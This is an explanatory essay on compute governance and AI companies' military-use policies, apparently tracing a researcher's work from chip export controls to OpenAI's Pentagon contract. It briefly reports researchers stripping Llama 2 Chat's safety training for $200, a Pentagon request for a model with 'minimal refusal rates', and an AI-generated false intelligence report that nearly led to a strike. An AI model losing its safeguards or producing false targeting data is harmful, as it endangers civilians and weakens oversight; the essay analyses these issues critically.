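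"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" also discusses a much more drastic form of allocation, a reserve that would buy most new AI chips and release them slowly. The reserve might fill half of every order and hold the rest for six months while officials judged whether society was keeping up. The paper leaves open whether anyone should have such power.

One enforcement proposal would give several parties joint control over risky training runs. Engineers would build a lock into AI chips so that a very large run could start only after each party had approved it with a cryptographic signature. A regulator, an independent auditor and an international body might each hold a key. The developer would describe the planned run, and the key holders would assess its risk before signing.

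Similar locks on nuclear weapons require more than one authorised person. The authors call the idea speculative and say it may be justified only in extreme circumstances. Key holders would need to know enough about a run to judge it, which could expose trade secrets, and any one of them could block a useful project.

### Risks and guardrails

Records of who uses compute could expose private or commercial information. Officials who could grant or withhold compute would have great power, which companies might try to capture and authoritarian governments might use to entrench themselves. Controls also weaken over time, because better algorithms and cheaper chips let developers reach the same performance with less compute or money each year. Buyers can get around controls by smuggling chips or renting them abroad.

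Some potentially dangerous models needed little compute to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations, around a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed. Researchers also removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat for $200, using one graphics chip.

The authors propose five guardrails:

- Governments should leave small-scale AI and ordinary computing alone. Data-centre AI chips made up only about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022.
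- Regulators should use methods that protect privacy, such as a check that reveals only whether a training run followed the rules.
- Controls should apply in advance only where the harm would be too great to deal with afterwards through fines or compensation.
- Officials should review thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year.
- Legislators should limit what regulators can demand and provide protections such as judicial review and safeguards for whistleblowers.

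These guardrails mostly protect people from the regulator. They do little about smuggling, and the first deliberately leaves small models outside the regulator's reach, even dangerous ones. The report proposes using the large clusters that governments can control to develop defences before cheaper hardware lets other people do the same damage. Whether this works depends on how long the controls delay them.

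### Military AI and the 2023 proceedings

The limit that matters most for Shoker's own subject is that specialised military AI could pose major risks while using little compute. The report says this in its introduction and adds that governments would probably need other ways to deal with such AI. A phone-analysis program like SKYNET would probably fall far below any threshold designed for models like GPT-4. Even when armed forces use a very large model, a regulator cannot learn from a record of its training whom they target with it.

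In 2023, Shoker and colleagues were more sceptical that controlling hardware would be enough to prevent misuse, because algorithms were improving and people could adapt existing models, use commercial ones or download open ones. They added that denying a state new technology does not address how it uses what it already has. Three of Shoker's co-authors on the 2024 report had also co-authored the 2023 proceedings.

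The two texts mostly answer different questions. Sastry and colleagues are mainly concerned with who can build the most powerful models, while the 2023 passage is about preventing misuse, including by states that already have the technology. Sastry and colleagues also concede most of the reasons for doubt given in 2023. They argue that regulating only the use of AI would fail because stolen or published models are so hard to trace, which is compatible with the earlier view that controlling hardware would not be enough.

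Openness about compute and export controls could interfere with each other. "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" suggests that openness could reduce suspicion between rivals and support confidence-building measures. It cites the Cold War "missile gap", when mistaken estimates of Soviet missiles created pressure for an American build-up. But it also acknowledges that export controls can worsen tensions. A government has good reason not to disclose how many chips it has if another country is trying to cut off its supply.

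### Export controls and legal thresholds since 2024

In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of the chips most useful for AI, and it has revised the controls several times since. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. Four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

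Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they could not legally buy, a loophole described in the 2024 report. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to close it with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is based there. Morrison Foerster puts the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Roughly 760 H100s would reach that limit. Running at 30 percent of full speed, they would need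 about 14 years to complete a run of 10^26 operations, so the rule covers far smaller users than Biden's reporting order did.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials feared that buyers there would divert them. Qualifying American companies are exempt from this requirement. The rule removes a planned control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

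The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). This is about 60 times the power calculated in the 2024 report for Amazon's 20,000-chip cluster. If the estimate is roughly right, it seriously weakens the claim that governments can keep people away from chips. It weakens the claim that large amounts of compute are detectable less, since an outside firm was able to make the estimate. The firm also expects that Chinese labs may respond to the new rule by training models at home and running them overseas.

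Compute thresholds have outlasted Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, about half the estimated amount used to train GPT-4. California's 2025 law on frontier models uses a threshold of 10^26. Lawmakers evidently find such thresholds convenient, but compute is only a rough indication of what a model can do.

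### Checking chips from the inside

Researchers have continued to develop the idea of building rules into chips. In *Part III* of a series on hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a separate processor attached to each AI chip that could prove to outsiders how the chip had been used. Such a device might eventually let rival governments verify compliance with an agreement without seeing each other's data.

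Each government would first have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie note the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and they expect similar worries about hidden flaws in a chip. Rival blocs could design the processor together, or each could supply one and have the device lock if the two gave different results. International staff would watch the factories, and a registry would track older chips without the device. Aarne and Petrie think a basic version could grow fairly quickly, but that existing protections against physical tampering may not be good enough.

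The report also suggests testing a random sample of about one device in 1,000 in detail. If somebody had tampered with 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one. But according to the report, a single compromised device might be enough to smuggle out a powerful model, and the chance of picking that one would be only 0.1 percent. Random sampling is therefore much better at detecting large-scale cheating than a single theft, though other checks might catch the theft.

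### The three-month gap

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the hardest test for compute governance. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the score of the best open model. On 3 December 2026, the gap was 93 days. The best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

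Other measures give a wider gap. Epoch AI found that it has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

A small gap doesn't prove that export controls failed, because it might have been even smaller without them. Training a model like Kimi also takes a lot of compute, so a government with authority over the developer could step in before release, but it would have far less control afterwards. Sastry and colleagues estimated that running one copy of a large model might take only a few dozen chips, far fewer than the 760 or so allowed under the new American rule. They suggested that compute governance may affect when people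 get a capability, rather than whether they do. Three months, or even ten, is very little time to build the defences their argument relies on.

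## 2025 to 2026: Leaving OpenAI and criticising AI companies' military policies

After the Geopolitics Team, Shoker worked on two other teams at OpenAI before leaving the company in June 2025. Colleagues there had often asked her for feedback on its military usage policies, which set out what armed forces may do with its models. She wrote an essay on such policies in late February 2026 but did not explain in it why she had left. By that spring she was a senior research scholar at the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, which had run the 2023 workshop with her OpenAI team.

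She says in the essay that the opinions are her own and that she relies only on public reporting. The essay therefore offers the judgement of someone who watched OpenAI's rules change from inside, but no internal evidence.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed contracts worth up to $200 million each to build AI prototypes for the US military. The Pentagon then wanted broader terms. Shoker recounted in *The AI-DOD Standoff and the Future of Autonomous Weapons at the Pentagon*, a Berkeley Risk and Security Lab podcast episode, that a strategy memo of 9 January 2026 called for AI companies to accept "all lawful purposes" language, which would let the Pentagon use their models for anything the law permits.

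Anthropic refused to let its products be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred contractors from using its products for military work, according to Fortune (2026). No American company had received that label before. A few hours later OpenAI and the Pentagon announced their own deal for classified networks.

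Defence officials said they needed to be free to use commercial AI in every lawful operation, as WBHM's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* reported. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, also worried that a rogue developer could sabotage a model the military depended on. Shoker considered the label government overreach and supported Anthropic's lawsuit against it, though she thought the company's two limits set a low bar.

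### Vague rules and "all lawful purposes"

Shoker's central claim is that the leading AI companies have no coherent policy on military use. Their rules are vague and change often, which she thinks suits executives because it preserves their "optionality", letting them take a contract later without openly breaking a promise.

Her main evidence is OpenAI's conduct. In January 2024 the company dropped its ban on all military use but still told customers not to develop or use weapons. By that August, according to Fortune (2024), Microsoft and the data company Palantir were offering services to American defence and intelligence agencies through a partnership built around OpenAI's GPT-4 model. In December OpenAI partnered with the arms maker Anduril on countering drones. The remaining ban on weapons could allow both projects, depending on what counts as a weapon.

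This history shows that the rules were loose and that they changed, but not that executives kept them loose on purpose. A company might write a vague rule simply because it cannot foresee how armed forces will use a general-purpose model. Shoker may have seen more evidence while she worked at OpenAI, but she doesn't cite it.

Shoker objects to "all lawful purposes" because governments interpret the law to suit themselves. She cites the Bush administration's memos justifying torture and the Obama administration's exclusion of some civilians from its collateral damage count, neither of which required Congress to change a statute. A promise to obey the law is a weaker safeguard when a government customer's own lawyers interpret that law.

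The Pentagon could reply that elected governments should decide how to fight wars, and that a private company has no better claim to make those decisions. Shoker largely accepts the point about companies. She writes that democracy can't survive on the goodwill of chief executives, and she asks companies to tell the public and their own employees what they allow. But she doesn't draft a better rule or say who should enforce it. When employees of AI companies asked her whether the "lawful purposes" language was strong enough to prevent misuse, she told them it depended on whether they trusted their leaders to respond if something went wrong.

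### What Directive 3000.09 permits

Shoker argues that Anthropic was asking for what American policy already required. She cites Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which she mistakenly calls the "Project Maven" memo. The directive covers autonomy in weapon systems and dates from 2012, five years before Project Maven began. The Pentagon last updated it in January 2023.

Her reading of the directive matters more than the wrong name, which does little harm to her argument. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous authors who consulted an expert in national security law, points out that the directive does not define the "appropriate" human judgment it requires. The US government has called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary by weapon or situation.

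The directive does not ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, but it requires senior officials to review most of them before development and again before they enter service. It is the Pentagon's own policy, so the Pentagon can change it without Congress.

Anthropic's limit was therefore stricter than American policy. This undercuts Shoker's criticism of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. By her account, he suggested on 26 February that he might support fully autonomous weapons for national defence in some cases, once the technology was reliable enough. She concluded that he was open to something less restrictive than existing policy, though she hoped she had misunderstood him. Her conclusion follows only if "appropriate" judgment always means supervising a weapon after its launch, which the directive does not say.

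She makes a stronger point when she says that such a commitment can change based on criteria nobody outside the company can see. Reliability is a sensible condition, but Anthropic would decide when the technology was reliable enough.

Reading the directive correctly also makes the dispute less puzzling. Shoker wondered why the Pentagon would fight a company that seemed to share its policy. She suggested that the two might have misunderstood each other, that officials might have taken any refusal as an affront to their authority, or that the two sides might disagree about what human judgment requires in practice. The last explanation now looks the most likely, since Anthropic wanted to rule out weapons that the directive allows, although officials' resentment at being refused may have made the dispute worse.

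### OpenAI's contract and its defenders

On 28 February OpenAI published part of its contract with the Defense Department in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the department. The company summarised one limit as "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". Shoker added a note to her essay saying that "direct" needed clarification. She expected OpenAI to accept its models being part of an autonomous weapons system and to look for an exception.

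The contract supports her suspicion. Under it, the Pentagon may use the system for all lawful purposes, but the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The summary omits both the word "independently" and the condition about existing rules. Because the directive requires appropriate judgment rather than human control of every attack, the clause may rule out very little that the Pentagon would otherwise have done.

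OpenAI replies that the contract is only one layer of protection. It says the models run in the cloud, not on drones or other devices in the field, and that it keeps control of its safety systems, including programs called classifiers that detect forbidden uses. It also says that employees with security clearances stay involved and that it can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it.

OpenAI also says that the contract locks in the relevant laws and policies as they stood, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by rewriting its directive. The published text only partly supports this. It gives the directive's date in a sentence about testing, but the sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. Astral Codex Ten's guest authors made a similar objection to the phrase "all lawful purposes". They also noted that a model in the cloud could steer a drone remotely,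 as a human pilot does.

Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, gave his personal view in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a post on his blog, Windows on Theory. He would have preferred his company to stay away from weapons and spying. But he thought critics focused too much on the wording of the contract, and that the real test would be the safeguards OpenAI built and its ability to monitor use. He did not believe anyone would run a killer drone on a large cloud model, because autonomous drones are useful mainly when an enemy cannot jam them, which requires the model to be on board. He thought OpenAI's models might eventually help people select targets, and he wanted very extensive testing first.

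Barak is right that a working filter blocks a request no matter how a lawyer reads the contract. But outsiders can't inspect the filter, while they can at least read the clauses OpenAI has published.

On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment that prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI also said that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use its services. The published changes did not alter the weapons clause.

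### The drone-swarm trial

Shoker's main example began before OpenAI's classified deal. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that a Pentagon trial for building drone swarms was using OpenAI models. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and Defense Autonomous Warfare Group ran the trial. An OpenAI spokesperson said the use of the company's open-source models in the trial would have to comply with its usage policy. According to Shoker, the model's role was to turn speech into digital instructions.

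Suppose an operator tells half of a drone swarm to fly north and search for vehicles. A language model converts the sentence into commands, and other software flies the drones. One could compare the model to a keyboard, because the operator has made the decision and the same tool could help search for missing hikers. On this view, OpenAI has helped with communication, not with building a weapon.

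The comparison fails when the order is ambiguous, because a keyboard transmits what somebody types, while a language model has to interpret what the operator meant. If the model drops the word "not" or picks the wrong group of drones, the swarm does something nobody ordered. When the swarm is armed, an interface that can change its behaviour is hard to separate from the weapon. Shoker makes a related point when she writes that the trigger is the least AI-like component of an AI weapon. Authority in such a system is spread across people and software, so a company cannot settle how responsible it is by saying that someone else's component fires the weapon.

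The word "direct" is similarly ambiguous. It could include issuing commands to drones, or mean only choosing their targets. The contract's word "independently" favours the narrower meaning, because a model that passes on a human order is not acting independently. Under that reading, OpenAI could keep its promise while its models worked inside an autonomous weapons system.

The trial also shows that OpenAI's defence of its later contract doesn't cover open models. Anyone can download one and run it on their own hardware, where OpenAI has no classifiers or staff. Barak's argument about jamming doesn't solve this, since a small enough model could run on the drone itself. OpenAI therefore relies mostly on its usage policy to restrict open models, and Shoker complains that the policy supports both readings.

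Shoker compares OpenAI's assurance with Google's in 2018, when Google called the object-detection software it supplied to Project Maven "non-offensive". After employees protested, Google did not renew the contract, and Palantir took over the work. She advises readers to be wary whenever a company says its technology has no "offensive" or "kinetic" use.

### Human oversight and long target lists

In March 2026 Shoker appeared on Jon Stewart's podcast, *The Weekly Show*, with Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, 2026). Scharre led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, according to WHYY's *AI and the future of warfare*.

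In the essay, Shoker says that countries still disagree about what "human in the loop" or "meaningful human control" requires. On the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab podcast, she said the more immediate danger came from decision-support systems, which sort intelligence and recommend actions to commanders. A ban on fully autonomous weapons does not cover these systems, because a person still approves the strike. In a later episode, *AI News Roundup*, she said the two limits were in some ways a "red herring" that distracted people from this problem.

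Her example was the American war with Iran, in which the military used Anthropic's Claude with the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system. She cited reports that the United States could select 1,000 targets a day, and doubted that people could check them properly at that pace. That is one target every 86 seconds, but if a hundred people shared the work in eight-hour shifts, each would have about 48 minutes per target. Judging how carefully the targets were checked therefore requires knowing how many people checked them, as well as the daily total.

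Shoker also discussed an American missile strike on a girls' school in Iran that killed about 175 people, most of them children. *The New York Times* traced the strike to a database that still listed the building as a military target. An outdated record could mislead analysts with or without a language model, so the case supports her argument only if a slower process would have caught the error. She said she didn't know whether Claude had sped up targeting, combined intelligence or only retrieved targets from a database.

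IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy institute memo, also warns that such tools can lead to misidentified targets and unintended escalation even where a human formally remains in control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's Human Rights Lead*, cites a September 2026 CNN report that the US military had nearly targeted a Chinese military ship because of a false intelligence report generated by AI. This incident fits Shoker's warning better than the school case does, since the AI produced the error.

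### Secrecy and the contracts

Shoker thinks civilians in war zones lose most from this, because several kinds of secrecy overlap. Nobody can fully explain why a language model gives a particular answer. Intelligence agencies and armed forces keep their work secret as a matter of policy, and confusion and disinformation obscure what happens on the ground. If a strike kills the wrong people, outsiders may be unable to find out whether AI played any part.

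Events after the essay support what she said about the contracts. Biddle (2026) recounted in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that The Intercept had to sue the government to obtain more than 400 pages of them, many heavily redacted. The companies had agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

In one document, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would rarely decline a military request. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this an early draft and said it had rejected the clause. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was labelled a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then told the reporter a few hours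 later to disregard the confirmation. OpenAI's explanation may well be true, but even with a lawsuit, a journalist could not establish which terms were in force.

### What OpenAI allowed by November 2026

Shoker predicted in February that company policies on military use would probably change again. OpenAI's changed on 8 July, when it published its *Principles for National Security Partnerships*, which do not categorically exclude targeting or offensive operations. The principles require "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, had endorsed that phrase in April, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026).

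OpenAI explains the phrase more fully than the Pentagon's directive does. People don't have to approve each action a system takes, but they must make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and other constraints. A drone that searched for tanks in a fixed area for one hour, and chose which to attack, might meet this standard even though it would be an autonomous weapons system. OpenAI says it will scrutinise such uses more closely and won't support systems that prevent people from exercising real judgment.

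Shoker's forecast that OpenAI would accept a role for its models in autonomous weapons was therefore a good one, at least on paper. The company also abandoned the distinction between offence and defence, which she had told readers to distrust because people can often describe the same capability as either.

On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) listed the same three limits that OpenAI had stated for its Pentagon contract in February: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons systems and no high-stakes automated decisions. The article attributes the weapons ban to OpenAI's July principles, but the ban's wording comes from the post that introduced them, *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). The principles contain no outright ban on directing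 autonomous weapons. OpenAI says the contract limits and the principles are consistent, which could be true if the contract is stricter. However, the contract language OpenAI published in February is looser than its repeated summary of the limits.

The July document also weakens part of Shoker's criticism. It is much more specific than the rules she described, although many of its details concern what OpenAI may permit. OpenAI now says, as she did, that companies should not settle these questions alone, and it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses, including autonomous weapons.

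The company has also hired people with relevant experience. In June Sarah Yager became its first human rights lead. She brought in international experts to test how its models respond in high-stakes situations. Forlini reported that Yager told an audience nobody had done this before, but OpenAI had credited Shoker with testing GPT-4 on international humanitarian law in 2023. In November OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as Army Secretary two months earlier, to advise on national security. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, quotes a business school professor who saw the appointment as part of a push for government work.

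OpenAI plans to treat its decisions on individual projects as precedents and to share them inside the company where law and security allow. It has not promised to publish them. Outsiders cannot tell from the principles alone whether OpenAI would approve a voice interface for an armed drone swarm.
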